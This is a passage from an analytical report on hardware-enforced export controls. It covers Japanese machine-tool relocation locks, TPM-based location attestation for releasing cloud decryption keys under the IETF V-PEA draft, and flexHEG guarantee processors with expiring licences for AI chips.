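A pledge is also weaker than a lock because it binds only the person who signed it. According to another JMTBA notice (2024), the pledge is a commitment to METI that lasts until the owner sells the machine to a third party or scraps it. The detector stays on the machine, so it also affects the next owner.

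### Diversions, and what is missing from the record

After 25 years, there appear to be no published figures on how many diversions the detectors have stopped, and no public case in which a tripped detector kept a machine from a weapons maker. Some of the benefit would go unrecorded anyway, since a smuggler who expects a machine to lock may never buy it.

The best evidence that detectors trip after forbidden moves is indirect. In an October 2021 letter, *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), JMTBA and CISTEC asked METI not to count cases as breaches when the detector had left the machine unable to cut, because nobody could use the machine for weapons in that state. The request would make little sense if this never happened. But JMTBA and CISTEC did not say how many cases there were, or whether any of the machines had been on their way to a barred user.

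They also conceded that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of end-user pledges. Many of these may be harmless. In *再移転をめぐる諸問題*, a talk on relocation problems from an exporter's point of view, Takano (2010) lists the paperwork that follows when a customer changes its factory layout without asking. Breaches remain a problem, and JMTBA's *工作機械の輸出管理講習会* (2025), a report on a course for newcomers to export control, lists examples of them and efforts to reduce them among the lecture topics.

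Reports of diverted Japanese machines are easier to find. METI (2025) acknowledges that Japanese machine tools have been used to make conventional weapons since Russia invaded Ukraine. The largest known case involves the Japanese lathe maker Tsugami. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) quotes Ukraine's sanctions commissioner as saying that a METI investigation found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 had turned up in Russia. METI told Tsugami to drop the dealers involved and to stop supporting its machines in Russia, since nobody could disable them remotely.

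None of the accounts reveals whether the missing lathes had relocation detectors. If they did, someone removed the detectors or obtained codes for them. If they didn't, the case shows only that some machines that needed the lock lacked it. There is some reason to suspect that the lathes had no detectors. The Insider's *Yen don't stink* uses customs records to show that Tsugami shipments to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China. Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used, so most of this trade was not in machines that legitimate factories had installed and later resold. Tsugami also manufactures in China, and METI's conditions apply to exports from Japan, so they don't cover a lathe that goes straight from a Chinese factory to Russia. Journalists posing as Russian buyers approached a Chinese dealer for StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines*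 (2025). The dealer said it could not supply the Japanese-made lathes, but offered anything from Tsugami's Chinese factory without asking who the buyer was.

A second investigation, by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, concerned China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Nikkei reviewed more than 900 tender and contract documents and identified one of the laboratory's technicians in footage of an advanced Japanese machine tool at work. According to the Online Journalism Awards' page on the project, *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*, the trades appear to have been legal for the Western companies. Table.Media's *German machines in China's nuclear program* (2023) lists DMG Mori among the makers whose products may have reached a Chinese nuclear research facility. Again, neither account establishes that the machines had detectors or that anyone defeated one.

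After DMG Mori withdrew from Russia, an internal investigation in autumn 2023 found that the few employees left in Moscow had sold 122 Russian-built machines without authority. DMG Mori identified three buyers, all civilian companies. It does not mention detectors in connection with these sales, but a code gives little protection if the people who can obtain it are the ones selling the machines.

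### The owner's loss of control

In January 2014, Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* reported the complaint of a workshop owner who had bought a Mori Seiki mill outright. Any move would shut the mill down, and getting it unlocked could take a month. Boing Boing objected that workshops now needed permission to rearrange their own equipment, and claimed that makers also used the locks to help repossess machines from customers behind on lease payments. Moody feared that manufacturers would put similar locks on many other products as satellite receivers became cheaper.

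Readers of Boing Boing disputed parts of this. One blamed the month's delay on a bad service company and pointed out that the maker's representative had quickly offered to help. Another had seen no evidence of repossessions, and noted that DMG Mori did not put the lock on machines it built and sold in the United States. A repairer with 20 years in the trade defended the lock because a moved machine needs recalibration. Without it, the moving parts can collide and cause expensive damage, which owners then try to claim under warranty. That risk justifies a warning, but it is a weak reason to stop the owner from using the machine.

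The complaint about resale and repair is stronger. Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines* asks customers to register a machine's new owner and location, and lists the services that follow registration, including the detector password, spare parts and repairs. A second-hand buyer therefore has to deal with the original manufacturer on its terms. JMTBA warns that an owner who breaks a pledge may also lose service on other machines not involved in the breach. The manufacturer can thus impose a penalty *F* without going to court, and neither JMTBA's notices nor METI's mention an independent body to hear appeals.

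Mazak's American president, Brian Papke, accepted that the restriction might make some customers reluctant to buy or worried about resale value, but said the company would go ahead regardless. Vernyi thought that moving a machine across the factory would be "no big deal", but that is true only when the maker responds quickly.

Several of Moody's readers asked why the machine could not run anywhere outside a list of forbidden countries. That would be far more convenient for owners, but the machine would need a trustworthy position at all times, and the satellite signals it would rely on are weak indoors and easy to imitate. Someone would also have to update the list. A lock that reacts to movement avoids both problems but is less convenient for the owner.

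Machine tools can last for decades, so a manufacturer may go out of business while its machines are still in use. JMTBA tells owners to consult the supplier before they move, resell, export or scrap a machine, and in the event of a bankruptcy, a merger or an evacuation from a disaster. If they cannot reach the supplier, JMTBA tells them to try the manufacturer. It gives no advice for owners who can reach neither, and METI's 2010 notice does not require manufacturers to leave the codes with anyone else.

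The lock gives the maker less power than the kill switch that NVIDIA refuses to put in AI chips. As METI defines it, the detector stops a machine only after a move, so the maker cannot use it to shut down a factory that has not moved its machines. By contrast, a time-limited licence on a chip would expire whether or not the chip had moved.

### What an auditor can examine

METI's rules do not require the detector to sign a report or keep a tamper-evident log. When an exporter applies for a licence on the relaxed terms, METI receives the manufacturer's written confirmation that the detector works and that the manufacturer will guard the code. This confirmation is a promise about the design, and METI cannot query an individual machine as a verifier can query a chip by sending it a nonce.

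JMTBA and CISTEC proposed sending METI three photographs after an unauthorised move: the whole machine, the control panel showing that the detector has tripped, and the serial number. These could satisfy an official that the machine was locked when photographed. They would not prove where or when the photographs were taken, and they would not help if the user later replaced the control system.

The manufacturer has the more useful records, which should show who asked for each code, what location they gave and who checked it. An auditor with access to those files could compare them with the export licences and look for machines whose owners have never asked for a code or a spare part. But the manufacturer wrote the files and also sold the machines, so a foreign government would have to trust that the files are accurate. The alternative is to visit the machines, which Takano described as costly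 even with an overseas office nearby, and in some cases practically impossible for small and medium-sized exporters.

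## Cloud servers that receive keys only inside an approved area

A relocation detector works because the maker withholds a code the owner needs until the maker has approved the new site. A cloud company's customer can withhold a decryption key in a similar way. The customer encrypts its data or AI model and releases the key only to a server that has given evidence of where it is and what software it runs. A server that has moved abroad keeps working, but it cannot read the customer's files.

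Customers want keys restricted by location because data residency rules require certain data to stay inside a border. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, cites two such rules. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, and a South Korean law forbids the export of data from state-led surveys. Such rules are hard to follow in the cloud because cloud services automatically shift work to whichever machines have room, which may be in another country.

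Most customers pick a region label, such as "Spain" or "Mumbai", from a menu and rely on the provider's promise to keep the work there. A large provider has good commercial reasons to keep that promise, but the label is only an entry in its own records, and neither the customer nor a regulator can check it. In slides for a March 2026 standards meeting, *IETF 125 — RATS WG Presentation*, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues write that region labels provide "zero cryptographic assurance". Looking up the server's internet address is not much more reliable. An owner can route traffic through another country, and Livingood, Pauly and Iyengar point out in *IP Geolocation Workshop Report* (2026) that these addresses were not designed to carry geographic meaning.

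### A location tag in the security chip

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an early approach to this problem, *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, as a draft in December 2012. The final version (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype that NIST built with Intel and other companies. The prototype relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that stores signing keys and fingerprints of the software loaded at start-up.

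The prototype has three stages. In the first, management software checks that a server started with approved firmware and an approved hypervisor, the program that lets several customers share one machine. Servers that pass form a trusted pool. In the second stage, the cloud can move a customer's work only between servers in the pool. In the third, the cloud also reads a location tag stored in each server's tamper-resistant hardware before it places or moves any work. Auditors can follow the results on a compliance dashboard.

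The organisation that runs the servers writes the tags. The hardware then protects them against hackers and careless administrators, which makes them more secure than labels in a database. But nothing measures the server's location, so a server shipped from Virginia to Frankfurt keeps its Virginia tag and passes every check.

Route Fifty (2013) reported that early use of the scheme was limited and that its complex workflow needed automating before it could work on a large scale.

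### Who does what in the IETF draft

Krishnan and colleagues propose replacing the typed-in tag with a reading from a location sensor. They submitted the proposal, V-PEA for short, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it is in its third revision, dated 13 June 2026. The contributors work for JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefónica, Oracle, Aryaka and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT.

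An earlier slide deck, the IETF's *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI*, gives a useful example. A Spanish bank runs an AI model on a rented server in Spain. The encrypted model sits in cloud storage, and the decryption key sits in a vault on the bank's own premises. The bank wants the vault to release the key only to an approved server on Spanish soil. V-PEA would divide the work as follows:

- The server contains a TPM, a location sensor and an agent, a small program that collects the evidence.
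- A checking service examines the evidence and reports the result.
- The bank's vault decides, on the basis of that result, whether to release the key.
- The TPM's manufacturer certifies that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.
- An administrator supplies the fingerprints of approved software and the boundary of the approved area.

The bank also sets the policies, such as how old the evidence may be and which checking services the vault trusts. A mobile phone operator can also sign a statement of where its network locates the server's modem.

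The cloud company is the prover here and the bank is the verifier, although V-PEA uses "verifier" only for the checking service. Because checking is separate from the decision, the bank can hire a specialist to examine the evidence while keeping control of its keys.

### The evidence bundle

The server sends its evidence as a bundle of nine required fields. The letters make the calculation easier to follow.

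| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | Public half of the TPM's signing key | Identifies the server |
| *I* | Hash of *K* and the sensor's identifiers, such as its serial number | Links the server to one sensor |
| *P* | Latitude, longitude and accuracy in metres, or a link to a zero-knowledge proof | Gives the location |
| *L* | Hash of the coordinates or of the proof | Fixes the location evidence |
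| *M* | Privacy mode, either "none" or "zkp" | Shows which kind of evidence *P* holds |
| *N* | Nonce from the vault | Prevents replay |
| *T* | Time at which the server assembled the bundle | Limits the age of the evidence |
| *D* | Hash of the agent program | Reveals a modified agent |
| *S* | The TPM's signature, called the seal | Binds everything together |

To make the seal, the server first combines seven of the fields into one hash:

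*Q* = H(*K*, *I*, *L*, *M*, *N*, *T*, *D*).

The TPM then signs *Q* together with *B*, its record of the firmware and operating system that the server loaded:

*S* = Sign(*Q*, *B*).

One signature therefore covers both software and location. *B* and *D* describe the software, *L* is a hash of the coordinates, and *I* identifies the sensor that supplied them. If software and location were signed separately, a cheat could combine a clean software report from one machine with a good location from another. With a single signature, replacing either part changes the data the TPM should have signed, so the signature no longer matches.

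To check the seal, the service recomputes *Q* from the fields it received, compares it with the value inside the seal and verifies the signature with *K*. If either check fails, it must reject the bundle. The draft's list of steps omits recomputing *L* from the coordinates in *P*, which the design needs. A service that skipped this step could accept a valid seal alongside edited coordinates.

### One request, from nonce to key

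Suppose the approved area is a rectangle around Madrid, from 40.0° to 41.0° north and from 4.2° to 3.2° west. The server is at 40.45° north, 3.60° west.

1. The server asks for the key to the AI model. The vault creates a nonce and gives it to the checking service, which passes it to the server.
2. The agent reads the sensor, which returns the coordinates with an accuracy of 30 metres.
3. The agent assembles the fields, and the TPM seals them.
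4. The checking service confirms that the nonce is the right one, that the time is recent and that *K* belongs to a registered TPM. It checks the seal and compares *B* and *D* with the approved fingerprints.
5. It tests whether the location lies inside the rectangle. A cautious policy would require the whole 30-metre circle to fit.
6. It sends the vault a result covering five points: the state of the platform, the state of the agent, the location, the period for which the result is valid, and how far to trust the location evidence.
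7. The vault finds that software and location have both passed and releases the key. The server decrypts the model and starts work.

The vault could also release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a credential. A credential is a short-lived certificate that the server shows to other services so they don't have to examine the evidence themselves. The draft recommends marking the certificate's location entry as critical. Software has to reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize a critical entry, so an old program refuses access instead of ignoring the location.

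Now suppose the cloud company has moved the server to Lisbon without telling the bank. If the sensor works properly, it reports 38.72° north, 9.14° west. The seal is valid and the software is approved, but the server is outside the approved area, so the vault does not release the key. The company might then try to cheat.

| Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Change the coordinates to Madrid after sealing | Fails, because *L* no longer matches them |
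| Send an old bundle from Madrid | Fails, because the nonce and time are wrong |
| Install an agent that always reports Madrid | Fails, because *D* is not an approved value |
| Copy the location fields from another server in Madrid | Fails, because *Q* no longer matches the seal |
| Give the sensor a false satellite signal for Madrid | Succeeds if nothing else contradicts the signal |

The check on the agent is weaker than it appears, because one passage of the draft makes the comparison of *D* depend on the customer's policy. A bank whose policy omitted the comparison would accept the doctored agent.

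### What the seal does not prove

Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a false signal is a fundamental limitation. The TPM seals whatever the sensor supplies, so the seal proves what an approved machine received but doesn't prove where the machine was. They forbid implementers to rely on the TPM alone as evidence that a location is correct, and want supporting evidence from independent channels.

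Their suggested scale of trust rates a single ordinary satellite reading "low". Comparing several satellite systems and checking for sudden jumps raises the rating to "medium", and confirmation from a mobile operator alone also rates "medium". A satellite signal that carries cryptographic proof of its origin rates "high". The top level combines such a signal with the operator's confirmation and a check for anomalies. The reasoning, which seems sound, is that an attacker would have to deceive two unrelated systems at once.

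The signature on the operator's confirmation currently covers only the location field *P*, not the nonce, the time or the server's key. A signature recorded in Madrid last year would therefore still verify today with the same coordinates. The only safeguard against such reuse is the approved agent, which is supposed to fetch a fresh statement each time. The operator's staff, or a government that can compel them, could also sign a false location.

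The hash *I* identifies a particular sensor but does not show that it is in the same building as the server. V-PEA assumes that an inventory or supply-chain record has already established this. If the Lisbon server could read its old receiver in Madrid over the internet, genuine coordinates would wrongly place the server in Madrid. Satellite signals also rarely reach server rooms, so a few machines with good reception may have to serve as anchors for a whole cluster. Each of the others must then prove that it is near an anchor, and the draft leaves the method to future documents.

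Signal timing could fill part of this gap, and V-PEA can accept it as another source of location evidence. Alpay and Alpay attach a location record to their chip certificate so that any later change to a landmark, a reply or the host's details can be detected. V-PEA goes further by sealing the location and the machine's identity together.

The key can also be misused after it leaves the vault. V-PEA checks the agent but not the bank's application, and leaves the connection between the two to a companion proposal. A server in Madrid could pass every test, receive the key and forward it to Lisbon. It could also decrypt the data in Madrid and send out a readable copy. The slides propose running the application on a confidential-computing server, which keeps a customer's memory encrypted so that the host cannot read it, but they list delivering the key from the vault to that server as unfinished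 work.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of processors with encrypted memory exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks they defend against. Researchers have extracted the keys that sign attestations by inserting equipment costing less than $1,000 between the processor and memory. Someone with physical access to one of these machines can therefore forge attestations that look valid. This makes location matter for security as well as for law, because outsiders can't do this in a guarded data centre.

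Rezabek and colleagues combine two signatures in response. The processor signs a report on the confidential machine, and a TPM certified by the cloud provider signs a report on the same start-up. The two reports must agree, which ties the work to hardware belonging to that provider. They built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and proved formally that it resists attempts to mix reports from different machines. But the method assumes the provider is a neutral party with too much reputation to lose by cheating. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that trusts Google but distrusts a small firm renting Google's machines. The method does not protect against the provider itself, and it identifies whose machine does the work without measuring where that machine is.

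### Proving "inside the zone" without coordinates

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In V-PEA's "zkp" mode, the server proves that it is inside the approved area and keeps its coordinates to itself. For the Madrid rectangle, it has to show that it used a latitude and a longitude satisfying

40.0 ≤ latitude ≤ 41.0 and −4.2 ≤ longitude ≤ −3.2.

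The prover turns these comparisons into a long calculation and commits to every step with hashes, so it cannot change them later. It then reveals the values at a small number of positions, chosen at random by another hash. The encoding spreads any error across so many positions that a false calculation would almost certainly show up in the sample. V-PEA uses the Plonky2 proof system, which needs no secret parameters that somebody would have to generate honestly and then destroy.

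The bundle contains a link to the proof and the proof's hash. The checking service downloads the proof, confirms the hash and verifies the calculation. If the link does not work, the service must reject the bundle, so an outage at the site that stores the proofs can stop the vault from releasing keys.

On its own such a proof is worth very little, because anyone can pick a point in Madrid and prove that it is in Madrid. It becomes evidence only if an approved program took the coordinates from the sensor, and that depends on the seal. Krishnan and colleagues accept this and also warn about mistakes in the calculation itself. If a programmer swaps latitude and longitude or slightly misplaces a boundary, a false statement will pass the mathematical check. They therefore require an independent audit of the boundary calculation before anyone uses it.

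Hiding the coordinates also removes information that could expose a faked location. The checking service can no longer detect that a server jumped 300 kilometres in a minute, so the server would have to run that test on itself. Krishnan and colleagues consider raw coordinates appropriate for data centres, whose addresses are usually known, and the extra computation unnecessary there. They recommend the private mode for phones and other personal devices. That mode protects privacy less when the zone is small, because a proof that a phone is inside one building reveals almost as much as its coordinates.

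### Chained nonces and the audit log

A bank may have to show its regulator a year later that the server stayed in Spain. V-PEA suggests an optional log in which each nonce depends on all the earlier evidence. Let *b*ₙ be the bundle from report number *n*. The checking service computes

*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, H(*b*ₙ)),

and derives the nonce for each report from the state of the log just before it:

*N*ₙ = HMAC(secret, *n*, *c*ₙ₋₁).

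HMAC is a keyed hash that only someone with the secret can compute. The server can't prepare bundles in advance because it can't predict the nonces.

Suppose somebody deletes report 42 to hide an hour in Lisbon. In an ordinary hash chain, the log's keeper could hide the deletion by recomputing every later value. Here, the deletion changes *c*₄₂, so the nonce in bundle 43 no longer matches, and the keeper cannot correct it without a new signature from the server's TPM. An auditor who has the secret can find the deletion from the log alone. Someone who controls both the log and the server could still have the TPM sign replacement reports, so it remains useful to keep copies of the log elsewhere.

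Krishnan and colleagues call this a Merkle audit log, but the formula produces a simple chain rather than a tree. With hourly reports, proving that a year-old bundle is in the log therefore takes more than 8,700 hashes, whereas a tree would need about fourteen. A computer can easily handle that many, but the chain makes selective disclosure clumsier.

The bundles in the log also don't record which boundary or list of approved software applied on the day, which the regulator would want to know. The bank controls the boundary, the list and the vault. If a bundle holds raw coordinates, the regulator can check them against its own map. If it holds a zero-knowledge proof instead, the regulator has to establish which boundary the bank's calculation used and can't substitute another.

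### Leases for servers that go offline

A server in a remote branch or on a ship may lose its connection for days. The checking service can give it a lease, which is a positive result that stays valid for longer, so that local work can continue. When the connection returns, the server should pass a new check before it receives another valuable key.

During the lease, the bank relies on old evidence. If a lease lasts 72 hours and someone removes the server in the first hour, the server's credentials could remain usable abroad for most of three days. Haas's five-day code for machine tools has the same weakness. V-PEA proposes that a checking service at the site cancel the lease when it detects tampering, but this helps only if the service notices the removal and is not under the thief's control.

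The March version of *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stated that the local service "MUST" cancel or refuse to renew the lease after signs of tampering, and that the work "MUST" pass a new check on reconnection. The June version changes both to "should" and places them in an appendix of operational guidance. A customer that wants a strict lease will have to require it in its own policy.

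### From coordinates to a country

Sensors return coordinates, from which V-PEA can establish that a server is inside a given polygon. Residency laws refer to countries, so someone also has to decide which polygon represents Spain, for example. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who should maintain the map of these boundaries, on what authority, and how to keep it current.

In the companion draft *Geographic Attestation Results*, Richardson (2026) explains why physical location and legal jurisdiction can differ. His example is the South Korean consulate in Los Angeles, which he treats as Korean for legal purposes although American jurisdiction begins a few metres away, possibly within the error of a satellite reading. Many lawyers would object that a consulate remains on the host country's territory and only enjoys certain protections there. Their objection strengthens the case for a recognised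 authority, because a more accurate sensor could not resolve it. Disputed borders are harder still, since governments disagree about whether a server in Crimea is in Ukraine or Russia.

Richardson's draft defines a format for the answer, with fields for country, subdivision and city. The format can also mark a place as an exclave, a piece of territory separated from the rest of its country, such as the Spanish town of Llívia inside France. The checking service may omit this mark and simply report the country. The bank therefore gets a clear statement that the server is in Spain, but it can't tell from the format whether the service's map was right.

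A human auditor can avoid much of the problem when the server stays in one building. In an appendix, Richardson describes an auditor who visits the machine with a tablet, connects the two by cable and sends a nonce. The machine signs the nonce, and the auditor certifies its location down to the cabinet and shelf. The certificate might be valid for months, compared with seconds for a satellite reading from a phone, although somebody could move the machine between visits.

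As with AI chips, a replica wired to the real machine elsewhere could fool the auditor. Richardson calls this a "Sock-Puppet" attack. He suggests making the lights beside a chosen port flash in a pattern, which would be awkward to imitate, but he considers this idea unfinished.

Foreign authorities may be able to obtain data even when the server is in the approved country. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data that it controls abroad. V-PEA mentions a separate Intel design for proving who possesses a machine, which could exclude providers of the wrong nationality. If the bank keeps the key in its own vault, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, at least while no server is using them.

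### The draft's standing and the working demonstration

V-PEA is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. In their March slides, Krishnan and colleagues asked the IETF's working group on attestation to adopt it, the usual step towards a standard. The IETF's *RATS Agenda* for July gave V-PEA and Richardson's draft ten minutes each. The group's mailing list for most of that month shows a call to adopt a different draft but none for V-PEA. Version 03 expires on 15 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

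Adoption would not certify any method of finding a location. Richardson (2026) wrote in a May message to the group, *what/where to work o geographic/positional remote attestation*, that the IETF would neither debate nor endorse such methods and that each customer would decide what to accept. A regulator that wanted a minimum standard of evidence would have to set one itself.

An open-source demonstration combines a TPM with two established programs, Keylime to check the evidence and SPIRE to issue credentials, and can produce the zero-knowledge proofs. Automated tests run the whole sequence from the seal to the use of the result. Krishnan and colleagues give no figures for its speed or how well it withstands a false location signal.

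The demonstration sends its evidence through the server's ordinary operating system. For customers who distrust that system, Krishnan and colleagues recommend using the separate controller that data centres use to manage servers remotely, but the demonstration does not include this route. The demonstration tries to get its location from a mobile modem, then from a satellite receiver. If neither is available, it reads the location from a configuration file. This is convenient for testing on a laptop, but a bank would have to turn it off, because whoever runs the server can write "Madrid" in the file wherever the server is.

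## AI chips sealed with a processor that enforces rules

A bank that withholds a decryption key from a server in Lisbon protects only its own files, and the server can still do other work. Stopping the server itself requires a check built into the machine, out of the owner's reach. Petrie and colleagues call their design for AI chips with such a check a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple had the original idea, and ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025.

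A flexHEG seals an AI chip, its memory and a second, much smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, in one enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and reads the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can record what the chip does, sign statements about it and block work that breaks a rule. It also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so it controls which other devices can read the results.

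The separate guarantee processor also makes the design easier to inspect, because it can be small, simple and public. AI chips contain many trade secrets, and manufacturers won't open them up for a rival government.

### Four uses of the same hardware

The firm in Johor could use the same sealed chips in four ways.

| Use | What the chips do | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Sign statements about their past work | There is no restriction |
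| Rules | Refuse large jobs outside the permitted area | Whoever signs software updates |
| Binding commitment | Refuse the same jobs until a fixed date, because the firm chose to accept this | Nobody, until that date |
| Expiring licence | Refuse large jobs once the licence runs out | Whoever issues licences |

If chips are set up only for verification, as with today's location reports, the firm can still run any job it likes. With the other three uses, the firm must defeat the enclosure before it can run a forbidden job.

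These three uses differ in who gains power over the chips. A rule normally applies to every owner, so it is hard to use against one of them. A licence issuer can refuse a particular owner, for instance after an audit has found something that the chip cannot observe. With a binding commitment, the firm restricts itself until a date it knew from the start.

### Proving compliance without showing the work

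In the most private form of verification, the official learns only a signed claim that a set of chips has always complied with ruleset *Y* up to time *X*.

To support such a claim, the guarantee processor writes a receipt for each piece of work, recording its input data and how much computation the chip did. When many chips work together, the receipts travel with the intermediate results so that later chips can add them up. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model, the combined receipt shows a total of 9. A further receipt can confirm that the total was below a limit of 10 without revealing the exact total, the model's design or the training data.

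Proving that chips never ran a secret large job requires accounting for all their available time. Over a 30-day month, 2,000 chips have 1.44 million chip-hours. If receipts assign 1.2 million of these to small jobs and show that the chips were idle or switched off for the rest, no time is left for a large one. For a location rule, the processor also has to confirm that the chip was in the permitted area whenever it ran a large job. It can measure the distance to a landmark and attest only that the chip was inside the area.

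The claim covers only the chips it names, so the official still needs to know how many chips the firm has. The ruleset must also be something a processor can test. A processor can count operations or compare a distance with a limit, but Petrie and colleagues point out that it cannot tell whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system wants to repair or exploit them. For rules that depend on purpose, the firm would have to show detailed records to an inspector and would lose much of its privacy.

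### Why a licence works where a stop signal fails

Suppose Washington learns that the Johor chips are now in Guangzhou and sends them a command to stop. The new owner controls every cable into the building and can block the command. With an expiring licence, the chip stops working on a set date unless the issuer sends a renewal. The issuer can therefore stop the chip by sending nothing, and an owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewal. According to Petrie and colleagues, this is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

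The licence is a short signed message with an expiry date. The guarantee processor checks the signature and compares the date with its own clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, adds that each licence can specify the oldest software version it permits, which forces owners to install updates. The message can arrive by any route, so the method also works for chips with no internet connection. A counter of processing cycles could replace the clock, but an owner might then leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later.

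A stolen chip stays useful until its licence runs out, as with a server's lease. A one-day licence would limit the thief to at most a day of computing, but every honest owner would need a new licence from the issuer each day.

### A location restriction, step by step

A location restriction works like a very short licence that the chip renews by showing where it is. Suppose the rule allows large jobs only within 300 km of a landmark in Singapore, and the chip has to confirm this once a day. In the checks on today's chips, the landmark usually asks and the chip answers. Here the chip can do the asking:

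1. The guarantee processor sends the landmark a nonce and starts its clock.
2. The landmark signs the nonce and sends it back.
3. The processor stops the clock and checks the signature against a public key it already holds.
4. It converts the delay into a maximum distance. A reply after 2 ms means that the landmark is at most 200 km away, so the processor allows large jobs for another day.
5. If the reply is late, invalid or missing, the processor tries again and then contacts any other landmarks on its list.
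6. If the day ends without a valid result, it puts the chip into a restricted mode that allows only small jobs.

A reply from Guangzhou would take at least 26 ms, so the chip would fail the check. It would also fail if the owner cut the cable. An honest firm with a network fault has until the end of the day to repair it.

Under today's checks, a smuggler has to copy a key from each chip. If the chip queries the landmark instead, the key worth stealing is the landmark's. Anyone who stole it could set up a false landmark beside the chips in Guangzhou and release every chip that accepts that key. The owner could also try to slow the chip's clock so that it measures 26 ms as 2 ms. The clock therefore has to be inside the enclosure, along with the sensors that Petrie and Aarne propose for detecting lasers, temperature changes and voltage tampering.

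### What the chip may still do

A chip can still be useful in restricted mode. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, a minimum of computing that nobody can take away, and compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any job on a small group of chips with little bandwidth to the outside world. A group that small would give its owner no more computing power than anyone could get from ordinary gaming chips. The baseline might also allow specific jobs that authorities have permanently approved, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards on.

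A permanent baseline protects owners, but any mistakes in it are permanent too, as with any sealed code. Its level is also hard to set, because a more generous baseline protects owners better but weakens the restriction. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions.

### The power of whoever runs the landmarks

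The operator of the Singapore landmark can restrict the Johor chips by not answering their requests, even when the chips are where they should be. If each request identifies the chip that sent it, the operator can do this to a single owner, which comes very close to the kill switch that NVIDIA refuses to build.

Petrie and colleagues suggest making requests anonymous, so that the landmark's operator cannot identify a chip's owner. They concede that the operator could ignore every chip that doesn't identify itself. Anonymity also does not stop an operator from cutting off a whole region. If one firm owns most of the sealed chips around Johor, cutting off the region has much the same effect as cutting off the firm.

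They also suggest that chips trust landmarks run by several states. If an American and a Chinese landmark are both in range and a reply from either is enough, neither government can shut down the chips on its own. But either could let the chips run outside the permitted area. China, for example, could move its server to Guangzhou and keep signing with the same key, and chips there would pass the check. If chips instead needed valid replies from the landmarks of any two out of three states, no state could do either of these things on its own, though two working together could. All three states would need servers within 300 km of Johor.

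### Two states bind their chips for a year

A binding commitment suits two parties who do not accept a common authority. Suppose states A and B each own 100,000 sealed chips and agree to run large training jobs only in data centres on a shared list. On 1 January, each state installs a commitment on its chips that lasts until 31 December. Every chip signs a report stating the rule and its end date, and the other state checks these reports. If B's government changes its mind in March, it cannot remove the rule from its own chips.

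Neither state wants to go first, because the other might then refuse to follow. Petrie and colleagues consider it difficult to have the chips make one side's commitment depend on the other's. They suggest that the two states take turns binding part of their stock. If each has 100,000 chips and they alternate in batches of 10,000, both are fully bound after ten rounds, and neither ever has over 10,000 more chips bound than the other.

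The end of the year creates the same problem. If both commitments expired on 31 December, each government would have to prepare for the other to start a forbidden job at midnight. So they also promise to renew early, for example by 1 October, and to take turns again.

| Date | If both renew | If B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Both are bound until 31 December | Both are bound until 31 December |
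| 1 October | Both extend by a year | A sees that B has not renewed and stops renewing its own chips |
| October to December | Both remain bound | Both remain bound while A negotiates or prepares |
| 1 January | Both remain bound | Both are free, apart from any batch A had already renewed |

The chips enforce the rule until 31 December, but not the promise to renew. A missed deadline still gives useful warning because it comes three months before B can act on its decision.

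The lock puts A at a disadvantage if B secretly defeats it. Suppose B finds a flaw in February that lets it bypass its guarantee processors in bulk. A's chips would stay bound by the rule until December. Allowing the two governments to lift the rule jointly would not help, because B would refuse to sign.

For this reason Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules. If A's chips are free to run anything, A can respond as soon as it catches B cheating, so B gains less by moving first. They compare the two with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race for AI dominance is worth *v*, while losing it, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth 0. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the state that cheats first would win a race without one,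 cheating pays when

*v*(1 − *c*)*w* > 1.

With *v* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, B would need at least a 74% chance of winning. With *v* = 2, 56% would be enough. These values are assumptions, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to *v*. The model still helps in choosing the length of a commitment. A twelve-month lock prevents a sudden exit, but it raises *w* for a state that has secretly broken its own lock. A shorter commitment would reduce that advantage but leave less time for a warning.

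### Past claims and future promises need different casings

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a claim about the past. If an inspector finds a broken seal on one of the Johor chips, the official can disregard everything that chip has signed since the last clean inspection. A firm that wants to look compliant therefore has good reason not to tamper with the casing.

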